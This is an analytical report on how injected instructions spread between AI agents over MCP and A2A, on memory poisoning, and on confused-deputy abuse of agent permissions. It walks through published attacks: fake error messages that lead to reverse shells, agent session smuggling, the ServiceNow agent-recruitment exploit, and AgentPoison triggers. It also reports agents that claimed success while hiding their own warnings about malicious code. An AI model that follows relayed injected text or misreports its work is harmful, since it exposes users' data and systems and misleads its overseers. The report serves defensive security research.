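# Transitive prompt injection, memory poisoning and identity abuse in networks of AI agents

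## How AI agents are connected and what they accept from one another

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, tools and usually some memory, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Companies now run several agents together and let them read one another's messages, share files and hand each other tasks. An attacker who gains influence over one agent can therefore sometimes reach the rest. The attacker's text may pass from agent to agent as if it were ordinary work (transitive prompt injection), or it may stay in an agent's memory and affect later work (memory poisoning). The attacker may also exploit permissions that one agent holds or lends to another (identity abuse).

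Suppose a company has one agent that reads incoming mail and another that answers questions from the customer database. The database agent has no mailbox and no web access. An email arrives that looks like a supplier's query about an unpaid invoice, but one paragraph asks whoever handles the query to attach the current customer list. The mail agent summarizes the email and includes attaching the list as a task. A coordinating agent reads the summary, gets the list from the database agent and passes it to a third agent, which mails it to the address in the email. The database agent never saw the email and did its usual job on a normal-looking request from inside the company.

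### What an agent reads

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. The program around it first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read before its next output, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, earlier messages, documents and the results of tools. If the model's output is a tool call (a structured request to search a mailbox, say, or to query a database), the program carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps. The model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so the program provides memory by saving notes or past conversations to a file or database and copying some of them into later contexts.

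Apart from what the model learned in training, everything an agent knows about its current job reaches it as text in a single sequence. Some of that text is instructions the agent should follow, and the rest is only information. Developers mark which parts are instructions and which are tool results, and they train models to give the instructions more weight. This helps, but the markers are themselves part of the sequence, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that holds only most of the time. An ordinary language model has no separate channel for data, as a database can. A programmer can send a database the query and the values to fill in separately, so that a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains.

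People may not want a strict separation between instructions and data. A user who writes "deal with whatever the landlord's email asks for" wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, but not every instruction that might appear there. To decide which ones to follow, the agent has to judge what the task is for, and models can get that judgement wrong.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

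Prompt injection is text from an unauthorised source that a model follows as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the model. In the indirect form, the text is in content that someone has asked the agent to process, and the attacker may have no access to the agent. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's CV, which contains a line telling the model to call this candidate the best fit for the post. The model reads both the employer's trustworthy prompt and the untrustworthy CV.

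Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve. At the time, they wrote, people assumed that the user was the one prompting the model. They demonstrated such attacks against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own, and they already listed worming, meaning spread from one system to the next, as a possible harm. Because these systems date from early 2023, their weakness is little evidence about current models. The paper's diagnosis was that such applications blur the line between data and instructions. This concerns how developers build the applications, and it also applies to agents.

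A direct injection works against the operator of the system, while an indirect one usually harms the user too. According to *Generative AI Models* (2024), a survey of risks for industry and public authorities, an indirect injection can keep both the user's and the operator's prompts from having their intended effect. The user may be unable to notice the injection, because an attacker can write it in Unicode characters that reach the model but don't show on a screen. The survey also considers the possibility that other applications reuse the model's output, which is normal in systems with several agents because each agent's output is read by the next.

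### Four ways of joining agents

In the first arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task and assigns the parts to several subagents. Each subagent receives a written assignment and returns a written result. Influence can also flow upwards, from a subagent to the orchestrator, as it first did with the supplier's email. The orchestrator reads everything its subagents return and has the most power to set other agents to work, so a bad result can do more damage than a bad assignment.

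Agents can also write to each other directly, without an orchestrator. This quickly adds routes between them. An orchestrator and four subagents have eight one-way links, while five agents that can all write to one another have twenty.

Shared files or memory can connect agents that never exchange messages. One agent saves a note in a project folder or a common memory store, and another reads it an hour or a month later, perhaps while working for a different user. Unless the store records these details, the second agent cannot tell who wrote the note or what the writer had been reading at the time.

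The remaining way to connect agents is an open protocol, a published set of rules for messages that lets an agent work with tools and agents its developer did not build. The two most relevant here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other.

### MCP and A2A

The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) describes a client-host-server design. The host is the application in which the agent runs. It can run several clients, and each client connects to a server, a program that offers tools or data. One server might provide access to the mailbox and another to the customer database. Whatever a server returns can end up in the agent's context. The descriptions of its tools also end up there, because the model has to know which tools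 it can call.

Older accounts of MCP describe sessions, in which the client and server agreed on terms at the start and the server could then keep track of the connection. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed these sessions. Each request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities, and a server that needs to keep state between calls issues an explicit handle, which it receives back as an ordinary tool argument (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host can still keep the agent's context between requests. In discussions of agents, "session" usually means one stretch of work on one continuing context, and memory poisoning concerns what persists after that session ends.

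Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) claims that over 150 organisations back A2A and that it is in production use in finance, supply chains and mobile platforms. This is a promoter's account, but it includes some specifics, such as Huawei making A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps.

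As Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains in a guide for developers, the protocol comes down to four objects:

- The agent card is a file in which an agent describes its name, skills, address and authentication requirements. It normally sits at a fixed path on the agent's web domain. Other agents read the skills when they decide where to send work, so a false card can attract work it should not get.
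- A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. It can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and it can pause while the remote agent waits for more input or for authentication.
- A message is one turn of communication. Its parts can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data.
- An artifact is what the task produces, such as a document.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also gives every message a role, using "user" for what the requesting side sends and "agent" for what comes back. The requesting side may well be an agent itself, so text that no human wrote or checked can arrive labeled "user". A developer who copies that label straight into the model's context gives the text the same standing as a person's request.

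A2A also keeps something like a session. A context identifier groups tasks and messages into one conversation, and an agent may use it to retain history, so that a new task inherits text from an earlier one. The designers of A2A assumed that the agent at the other end is opaque, meaning that its tools, memory and plans are hidden from the requesting agent. This allows competitors' agents to cooperate, but an agent that receives an answer cannot see what the other agent read before giving it.

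The specification's security rules require agents to check on every request whether the caller has the right to make it, and production systems to encrypt their connections. These rules establish who is calling and what the caller may do, but not where the caller's words came from, so a compromised agent can pass the checks with its own valid credentials. The specification also requires developers to sanitise user-provided content against injection attacks. Programmers know how to do that for code, but it is much less clear what sanitising would mean for prose that a language model is going to read.

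### An example network

IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a shop where an inventory agent accesses the stock database through MCP and alerts an order agent when an item runs low. The order agent then uses A2A to place orders with suppliers' agents. The invented company with the supplier's email has a similar layout, using MCP internally and A2A to communicate with outside agents. Its five agents have deliberately narrow jobs.

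| Agent | What it reads | What it holds or can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Email from anyone, assignments from the orchestrator | Writes summaries; holds no secrets |
| Records agent | Requests from the orchestrator | Queries the customer database |
| Outbox agent | Requests from the orchestrator | Sends messages and files out of the company |
| Orchestrator | Staff requests, and results from all the others | Assigns work to the others |
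| Travel agent | Requests that arrive by A2A, and whatever its own operator lets it read | Books trips; belongs to another company |

To steal customer data by injection, an attacker needs a way to get instructions in, an agent with access to the data and a way to get the data out. Each agent in this network provides only one of these. The mail reader lets instructions in, the records agent has access to the data, and the outbox agent can send data out. The network's designer would probably feel fairly safe, because a single agent with all three would be a much more obvious target.

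The separation holds only if the mail reader's output cannot steer the other agents, but the orchestrator's job is to steer them based on the results it receives. In the supplier case, the mail reader was the entry agent, the first in the network to read the attacker's text. The demand then made two hops, from the mail reader to the orchestrator and from the orchestrator to the records agent. It was reworded by a model at each hop, so the records agent never saw the original email. Only experiments can show whether real models pass such demands on, and how often.

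An itinerary from the travel agent is outside text, just like an email, but it reaches the orchestrator without passing through the mail reader. Any trip details the orchestrator sends to the travel agent leave the company without passing through the outbox agent.

### Text, stored state and authority

Three different things can travel between these agents, and defences against one may do nothing about the others.

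The simplest thing one agent can pass to another is text. The attacker's words, or a paraphrase of them, enter the next agent's context, but they have an effect only if that agent's model follows them as instructions or treats them as true. The effect ends when that context ends, unless something has saved the words.

Stored state is saved information, such as a memory entry, a line in a configuration file or the history of an A2A conversation. Suppose the orchestrator had saved a note that this supplier always receives the customer list. Even if the company deleted the email the same afternoon, the note would remain and would look like the company's own, and an agent that never saw the email could use it in March.

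Authority is permission to act. The records agent released the list because the orchestrator had the right to ask for it, so the attacker benefited from that right without having it. Security engineers call a program in the orchestrator's position a confused deputy, meaning one that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who has none. Credentials can also transfer authority. An OAuth token, for example, is a string that lets its holder act for a user within set limits. An attacker who steals a credential may not need to manipulate any model.

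Real attacks mix text, authority and stored state. The supplier's email relied on text until it reached the orchestrator, then on authority. A saved note would have added stored state. Distinguishing the three is still useful because a filter on today's messages will not find a memory entry from last week, and wiping the memory does not cancel a stolen token.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list from the software-security organisation OWASP, sorts the risks by kind of failure. Goal hijack (ASI01) and insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) mostly concern text; memory and context poisoning (ASI06) concerns stored state; and identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) concerns authority. Other entries include supply-chain weaknesses (ASI04) and cascading failures (ASI08). The supplier's email would fall under at least ASI01 and ASI03. TechRepublic's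 *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI07 as covering unauthenticated or unprotected messages. By that summary, the email fits ASI07 badly, because every message between the company's agents was genuine.

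## Injected instructions that one agent passes to the next

In the supplier case, the records agent did what an outsider wanted without reading the outsider's words. This is transitive prompt injection, which reaches an agent through another agent that read the attacker's text first. The wording may change along the way, as long as the instruction stays the same. Self-replicating prompts, which also include an instruction to copy them, are a narrower category.

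An indirect injection, such as an instruction in an email that a mail-reading agent follows, becomes transitive when the orchestrator acts on that agent's summary. One attack usually involves both kinds of injection, at different agents. A company that scans its incoming email may not check the summaries its own agents write.

A false claim can spread along the same route without being an injection. Suppose the email had said only that the supplier's bank account had changed. The mail reader reports the new account number, and an agent that pays invoices sends money to it. Both agents did their normal jobs with false information rather than following an attacker's order, so a filter that looks for commands would find none. The distinction is not always this clear, because a false statement can be worded so that only one response to it makes sense.

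Tool descriptions enter an agent's context, so whoever writes one can hide an instruction in it. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists this as a known attack on MCP and notes that an A2A agent card can carry hidden instructions in the same way. Each agent that connects to the tool reads the poisoned description directly, so this is transitive injection only if one of those agents then writes the instruction into a message to another agent.

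### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking transitive injection worse than an injection that stops at one agent goes roughly like this:

1. The receiving agent reads other agents' messages in the same context as its instructions.
2. The agent in between keeps the attacker's demand intact enough to work.
3. The receiving agent follows a request from a fellow agent more readily than it would follow the same request in an email or on a web page.
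4. The receiving agent can do things that the entry agent cannot.

If all of this holds, an attacker who can reach only the weakest agent in a network can use the strongest one, and is more likely to succeed than by approaching the strongest one directly. The injected instructions reach the next agent only through a shared context or a faithful relay, and the attacker gains by going further only if that agent has extra powers. Greater trust between agents is the premise with the weakest evidence, and it isn't strictly necessary, though it would make the attack easier.

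### Reports that decide the next step

An orchestrator has to act on what other agents tell it. If a subagent reports that a file won't open, the orchestrator is supposed to try something else. This complicates one possible defense against injected instructions, which is to mark every message from another agent as data and train models not to take orders from data.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack in which one agent passes injected instructions to another. The paper tests it on three open-source frameworks for running several agents together (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). In the simplest version, the user asks the system to show the contents of a file. The file contains a fake error message saying that access is denied and that the file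 must be run as a program before anyone can view it. The file-reading agent reports the error to the orchestrator. Trying to complete the user's request, the orchestrator tells the code-running agent to run the file, which opens a reverse shell, a connection that gives a remote attacker control of the computer. In the web version, a web page first gets the system to download such a file.

The researchers tested each pairing of orchestrator and model 60 times, with ten runs for each combination of two wordings of the user's request and three styles of error message. They altered the code-running agent so that it left a harmless marker instead of launching the attack.

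The paper reports that the web attack succeeded in 45 to 64% of runs, averaged across models, but this range seems to contain an error. Averaging the paper's results for each model gives 67, 70 and 77% for AutoGen's three orchestrators, whereas the summary table lists 58, 64 and 58%. Those are the averages for the local-file attack, so the two columns were probably swapped. The corrected range for the web attack would run from under 50% (MetaGPT) to 77%. Some combinations were far from these averages, with the web attack succeeding in 2% of runs on MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash and in every run on AutoGen's round-robin arrangement with GPT-4o-mini.

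The round-robin arrangement has the highest average of the three, even though its agents act in a fixed order and no orchestrator chooses who goes next. As in the other two arrangements, each agent sees part of the history of what the other agents have said and done, and this shared history seems to be enough for injected instructions to pass from one agent to the next.

Triedman and colleagues call the material they exploited metadata, meaning status reports, error messages and other information that guides the work, as opposed to the content the user asked for. They argue that this makes their attack different in kind from indirect prompt injection. As support, they ran three older injection wordings on the same systems, and these succeeded in 0 or 1% of runs wherever the team tried them. But the fake error message is also an indirect injection, since it sits in a file or page that the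 user asked to see. The comparison shows that an instruction disguised as a routine obstacle works where three cruder ones fail. A low success rate for old attack wordings is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

### What survives the relay

The evidence is mixed on whether an injected instruction weakens at each hop between agents. One would expect it to, because a model may leave the instruction out when it summarises, or notice something wrong and refuse.

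The researchers behind Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* got a supervisor to pass on a payload word for word. Their target was a demonstration application for Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents, in which a supervisor directs three agents that deal with energy forecasts, solar panels and peak loads. All four ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model. The researchers played an ordinary user of the application's chat window and worked in four stages:

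- They sent a test message whose answer revealed whether a supervisor handled every request or a router sent simple ones straight to a subagent.
- They asked for a general description of what the subagents could do. The supervisor had instructions not to reveal its agents or tools, but it described their functions well enough for the researchers to infer each one's job.
- They wrote a request that clearly belonged to the solar-panel agent and told the supervisor to forward the enclosed text without paraphrasing it.
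- The solar-panel agent followed the forwarded text and opened a support ticket ordering a refund and free credits for the attacker. The tool's log contained the attacker's content exactly.

This is good evidence that an agent can relay instructions accurately, but weaker evidence about attacks from outside, because the supervisor is meant to carry out the chat user's requests and here the chat user was the attacker. Unit 42 gives no success rates. The researchers had also left Bedrock's protective features off, and when they turned on its prompt-attack filter, it stopped every attack they had tried.

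Injected instructions that require several steps succeed less often. On Crew AI, Triedman and colleagues also tried to steal data, which required the agents to compile a profile of the user, download a script and send the profile to the attacker. With GPT-4o in every role, a malicious web page opened a reverse shell in 62% of runs but extracted the data in only 27%. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the figures were 43% and 3%. The researchers think that more capable orchestrators carry out multi-step attacks more reliably. If so, a better model may follow injected instructions less often but be more useful to the attacker when it does follow them.

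Their transcripts also show cases where the attacker's request passed from agent to agent but the warnings about it were lost. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the problem, and the orchestrator had the code run. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused outright. The file-reading agent then produced its own reverse shell, with a comment saying not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. A summary is meant to keep what the next agent needs for the task, so if the attacker's request has become part of the task, ordinary summarising can help the attacker.

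### Whether agents trust each other more than outsiders

"Trust" here means only that a model complies more often when a request comes from another agent. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 models that were current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. According to the abstract, models that resist an attack from a user or a document will run the same payload when a peer agent requests it.

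In each test, the attacker wanted an agent to unpack and run malware on its host machine. The command could arrive in three ways. In the first, a user typed it to an agent with terminal access. In the second, it was in a document as tiny white text on a white background, where an agent with a terminal would find it while looking something up for an innocent user. In the third, the agent that read the document had no terminal and had to ask a second agent to run the command. The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious prompt and ran each up to three times per model.

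| How the command reached the agent that could run it | Models that ran it at least once (of 18) | Models that ran it with only a "ping" tool (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by a user | 17 | 3 |
| Hidden in a document | 15 | 3 |
| Passed on by another agent | 18 | 0 |

The middle column is less dramatic than it looks, because Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if a single run out of as many as 18 succeeded. A model that ran the malware one time in ten would be counted as vulnerable in about 85% of series of 18 runs, assuming the runs were independent. The paper also has results for individual prompts. The most effective prompt hidden in a document succeeded 77.8% of the time, and another prompt succeeded 100% of the time when it went through a peer agent. So the difference between the two routes seems real, though smaller than the claim that every model is vulnerable might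 suggest.

Only three of the 18 models resisted instructions from either the user or the hidden document. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document but obeyed the user, while Llama 4 resisted both. The claim that models refuse a human and then obey another agent therefore rests on Llama 4 alone.

Trust between agents may not be the only explanation for this result. The researchers say it is the only one left, because they kept the agents' internal structure the same in every test, but at least two other things changed. The malicious prompts used capital letters, urgency and demands to ignore prior knowledge, while the first agent passed on only the bare command, so the second agent saw a less suspicious text. The second agent also had a different job, since it existed solely to execute what other agents sent it. A model in that position might run a plain-looking command no matter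 who had sent it. The researchers themselves suggest something similar when they write that for these models "capability implies permission", meaning that the models treat having a tool as reason enough to use it. Five of the models ran the user's command even after recognising it as malicious, with no other agent involved.

The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. In a follow-up test, the researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool that could only check whether a network address responds, and they attached the malicious command to the address. All three models passed the full text to the tool when it came from a user or a document, and the command ran. When the text came from a peer agent, the receiving agent kept only the address, and the attack failed every time. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models simply trusted their peers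 more. The researchers' explanation is that nobody had manipulated the receiving agent, which was just doing its narrow job.

Triedman and colleagues' results have a similar ambiguity. When asked directly to open a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused in 72% of runs and never opened one. Yet with GPT-4o in AutoGen, the web page led the agents to open one in 58 to 73% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. The second test added a relay, but it also disguised the request, which was openly harmful in the first test. A clean test of trust would give the same model the same words, tools and job, and vary only the stated sender.

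The right defense depends on why models follow injected instructions relayed by other agents. If models defer to other agents simply because they are agents, developers could perhaps train them not to. If passing a request through another agent removes the signs that made it look suspicious, the receiving agent has little left to detect, and training it to be more suspicious might mostly make it refuse legitimate work. I put more weight on the second explanation, but the published experiments can't settle it, and they all used models that are now more than a year old.

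### Powers that the first agent lacks

The network's designer decides whether the receiving agent has useful powers. The ping test supports the idea that a designer can keep those powers small, but it is easy to misjudge how small they are. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test with a seemingly harmless tool built on a standard file-search program, which has an option to run a command on each file it finds. With this tool, the attack through a peer succeeded on all three models.

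A commercial product offers a fuller example. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support, and Now Assist is its set of AI agents. In November 2025 AppOmni, a company that secures business software of this kind, published an attack on Now Assist which its researcher Aaron Costello called second-order prompt injection. It worked because agents there can find and recruit each other without anyone having placed them in a common workflow. Three settings made this possible, all of them on by default:

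- The underlying language model supported agent discovery, as both of the models on offer did.
- Agents that an administrator published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team.
- Publishing an agent also marked it as discoverable by the rest of its team.

Costello published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorises support tickets and can read them. The other manages records and can read, create and update them. The attack then ran as follows:

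1. Using an account that could open tickets but could not read other people's, Costello opened a ticket. In its description he wrote that any agent reading it must first copy the text of a certain other ticket into this one, and that it could look for other agents to help if it was unable to do this itself.
2. An administrator set the categorising agent to work on the ticket. The agent read the description and took the copying to be part of its job.
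3. It had no tool for changing records. A background component that manages the agents' work therefore needed another agent, and a second component searched the team for the most suitable one. It found the record-management agent.
4. The record-management agent read the protected ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket.
5. The attacker opened their own ticket, as they had every right to do, and read the contents.

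The agents had the administrator's privileges because Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of the person who started the interaction, no matter who wrote the text they are reading. ServiceNow's access controls stopped the attacker's account from opening the protected ticket directly, but they allowed the administrator to open it, so the agents became confused deputies even though every permission check worked correctly. The record-management agent had the same privileges as the categorising agent, but it also had the tool the attack needed.

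ServiceNow's own prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email record contents out of the system.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security team confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified the documentation. This position has some merit, since the feature exists to let agents recruit other agents, administrators control every setting involved, and Costello agrees that the attack works only where tools run without human supervision. But the grouping happens automatically and, he says, often without customers realising it, so it is hard to say that those customers accepted the risk. He recommends supervised operation for any tool that changes records or sends email, and separate teams for agents with separate jobs.

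AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour and promotes it in the same article. Costello describes his own tests and reports no success rates or attacks on customers. But the tests show that a commercial product's default settings could produce the combination that the laboratory studies built on purpose.

### Extra turns in an A2A conversation

The attacks described so far rely on a fixed piece of text that must remain effective as it passes between agents. An attacker who controls a whole agent can do better, because that agent can reply. Unit 42 has demonstrated such an attack, which it calls agent session smuggling, on A2A. The victim's agent sends a normal request to a remote agent. Before answering, the remote agent sends further messages in the same session, containing questions or instructions unrelated to the request. It then returns the answer as expected.

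A2A lets a remote agent pause to ask for more input. The travel agent in the invented company may need to ask the orchestrator about dates or a passport, so the orchestrator can't treat every follow-up question as hostile. Both sides also keep the conversation history, so the attacker's agent can build on earlier answers and adjust its approach.

For both demonstrations, Unit 42 built a financial assistant that served the user and a malicious research assistant connected to it over A2A. In one, the user looked at an investment portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. By answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and the inputs they took, and the user's whole conversation up to that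 point. The log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer, all part of the smuggled exchange.

In the other demonstration, the research assistant sent the financial assistant additional "requirements" while handling a request for news, which led it to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. This attack assumes that the attacker already knows the financial assistant has a tool for buying shares, which is the kind of information the first demonstration extracted.

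In both cases the user got the news summary they had asked for. The researchers could see the smuggled turns because their developer interface displayed every internal step. They expect that a normal chat product would show only the final answer, which seems likely, but the demonstrations didn't test this on any product.

This is transitive injection only if an outsider's text has taken over a legitimate remote agent. If the attacker built the remote agent, the financial assistant is the first agent compromised, and the attack is an ordinary indirect injection, except that the remote agent can adapt its messages to the assistant's replies. The danger to the user is the same. Unit 42 says that the technique reveals no flaw in A2A and would apply to any protocol that keeps a record of earlier turns. It considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents, and it had not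 seen the attack in real use.

### Protocol pivoting

In October 2026, findings by the independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin drew attention to attacks that occur where two protocols meet. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, he demonstrated them on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, France's interministerial digital service and the US federal government. An agent picks up a malicious instruction from some content and passes it as a routine task to the next agent, which carries it out, although the system might have rejected the same command from an outsider. Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting. In the same report, Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that it is essentially a variety of prompt injection.

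*ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the two flaws whose details are public. One was in Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases. An attacker could use a redirect to make the server send requests to internal addresses closed to the outside world. Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.5.0. The other flaw, rated 2.7, was in a Rapid7 tool for exporting data and let an attacker insert content into a database query.

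Both are familiar kinds of web-security flaw, and both are in the program at the end of the chain. An attacker who could influence a single agent's tool calls might exploit either of them without a second agent. The severity scores therefore describe the servers and don't measure how readily one agent accepts a bad instruction from another, which would be the new part of the attack. Neither news report gives success rates for that step.

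*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an Internet-Draft from June, describes the general pattern in four steps. An Internet-Draft is a working document without the status of a standard. First, an injected instruction enters content that an agent is processing. The agent uses an MCP tool on an internal service, then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first. The second agent then negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The draft calls the whole subject "an area for further analysis".

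Vervier seems to be right about the classification, because the first of the four steps is an injected instruction, and whether an injection is transitive doesn't depend on which protocol carries the message. The name may still be useful for pointing out a gap in responsibility. According to Syed, an MCP server treats the values it receives as already vetted by the authorised application that sent them. An A2A agent that accepts a delegated task relies in a similar way on the agent that sent it. Each team can therefore secure its own protocol and still leave the text unchecked, because it assumes someone else has checked it.

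### The chance that an attack gets through

Suppose that the mail reader puts the attacker's demand into its summary with probability 0.6. Given such a summary, the orchestrator passes the demand on with probability 0.5, and given the orchestrator's request, the records agent complies with probability 0.8. These numbers are invented. The chance that the attack gets all the way through is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24.

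However many agents a path includes, an attack along it can't be more likely to succeed than the entry agent is to follow the injected text. Whether transitive injection is worse therefore depends on what the network is compared with. The network is clearly worse than a lone mail reader that holds no secrets, because it gives the attacker a 24% chance of getting the customer list. But a single agent might read the mail, query the database and send messages out. If that agent follows the injected text with probability 0.6 and needs no other agent's help, splitting its work among several agents cuts the risk by more than half. The benefit shrinks as the later agents become more compliant, and it would disappear if they did everything they were asked.

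An attacker may also have several ways in, such as an email, a shared document and an itinerary from the travel agent. With three paths, each with a 0.24 chance of success and each independent of the others, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.24)³ ≈ 0.56.

But independence is a doubtful assumption. The paths often share an agent. If all three start from the same decision by the mail reader and separate only afterwards, the chance that at least one succeeds drops to about 0.47. The agents may also run on the same model, in which case a wording that fails on one will probably fail on the others. A shared filter has a similar effect. If the paths always succeeded or failed together, three would give the attacker the same 0.24 chance as one.

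So the calculation that assumes independence probably overstates the chance that at least one path succeeds, but it greatly understates the chance that they all do. Three independent paths would all succeed only about 1.4% of the time, whereas three that always succeed or fail together would all succeed 24% of the time. The same applies to separate companies that run the same model with the same default settings, so wording that works against one has a good chance of working against the rest.

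## Memory poisoning: instructions that outlast the session

Transitive injection works only if every agent on the path cooperates during a single job. Memory removes that time limit. If the orchestrator saves a note saying that the supplier always receives the customer list, the attacker can wait until somebody next deals with the supplier.

Memory poisoning means placing text in an agent's stored memory or configuration so that it influences later sessions. It takes three steps:

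1. Writing: the attacker's text, or something a model derived from it, enters storage that survives the session.
2. Return: the program copies that text into a later context, either because a search found it or because the program loads the file at every start.
3. Action: the model follows the text as an instruction or relies on it as a fact.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, puts the cycle into two equations. Let M_t be the contents of memory after session t, x_t the user's request in that session, and τ_t the record of what the agent read and did. Then

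c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t) and M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t).

Before the session, the retrieval step ρ selects the memories c_t that are relevant to the request. Afterwards, the write step U updates the memory from the session's record. The benchmark's attacker controls only something the agent observes during one session, and changes neither these steps nor the user's requests. But the attacker's text is part of the record, so the ordinary write step may save it. Retrieved memories then shape the next record, which also goes into memory, so a single poisoned entry can produce others.

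An ordinary injection lasts only as long as the context that contains it. Poisoned training data lasts much longer because it changes the model itself, and so affects every product built on that model. Memory poisoning doesn't change the model and affects only the agents that read the memory. In principle, the victim can remove it by deleting the right entries.

### Where agents keep state

Many agents keep a searchable store of past work. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence for such stores, points out that nearly every interaction adds an entry, so an attacker can plant one through the same process that makes the memory useful. The program often presents retrieved entries to the model as examples of how the agent handled similar requests. A poisoned entry presented this way needn't contain a command, because the model tends to copy what it apparently did last time.

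A notes file is simpler. The agent writes down its progress or facts about a project and later reads the file back. The attacker's text doesn't have to be selected by a search, but the attacker has less control over when the agent reads it.

Configuration files usually hold standing instructions from the developer or user, and the program loads them before any request arrives. An agent with general file access may be able to edit its own configuration, which is why some self-replicating prompts write themselves there.

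Any of these can also be shared. The table gives the usual arrangement, though products differ.

| Where the state is | Who can write to it | When the text returns | How the model tends to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable store | The agent, drawing on whatever it has processed | When a later request resembles the entry | As past experience or an example to copy |
| Notes file | The agent, and often the user | When the agent opens the file | As its own earlier findings |
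| Configuration file | The developer or user, and sometimes the agent | At every start | As standing instructions |
| Shared store | Every connected agent or user | When any reader's request matches | Much like the reader's own memory |

Storing text in an agent's memory often gives it more authority. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), on attacks between apps that share one ChatGPT conversation, describes how the model could save text from a malicious app as a user preference. The saved entry then shows no sign that it came from an outsider. Summarising can have a similar effect, which *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls memory laundering, where the agent stores a summary of contaminated material and reuses it later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. One reason may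 be that a filter that looks for suspicious commands in incoming documents has little to detect in a note written in the agent's own words.

### How an attacker chooses the moment

In a searchable store, an embedding model turns each entry and each new request into a vector (a long list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program compares a request q with the key k of each entry by the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

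sim(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖),

and copies the K entries with the highest values into the context.

K is usually small. If it is 4, a poisoned entry only has to match the query better than the fourth-best legitimate entry. An attacker who wants the entry retrieved when someone asks about a particular supplier can word it like such a question. The agent will rarely retrieve it for unrelated work, so tests on other topics are unlikely to reveal it.

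*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) took this kind of control much further. The attacker can write a few entries directly into the store and knows which embedding model the store uses. The attack also depends on a trigger, a short phrase that must appear in the later request. A search program looks for a phrase that moves any request containing it away from the clusters of normal requests and close to other requests with the same phrase. The poisoned entries also contain the phrase, so they become the nearest neighbours of those requests. The search also favours phrases that read naturally and lead the model to the attacker's chosen action.

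The researchers tested this on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent, which writes code to query medical records, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models. On average, 81% of requests with the trigger retrieved only poisoned entries, and 63% ended in the effect the attacker wanted. The abstract's "over 80%" success rate matches the retrieval figure, so it overstates how often the attacker got the intended effect. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point. The abstract also says the poison made up less than 0.1% of the store, which is right for the driving agent (20 entries among 23,000) but not for EHRAgent (two among about 700, or 0.3%).

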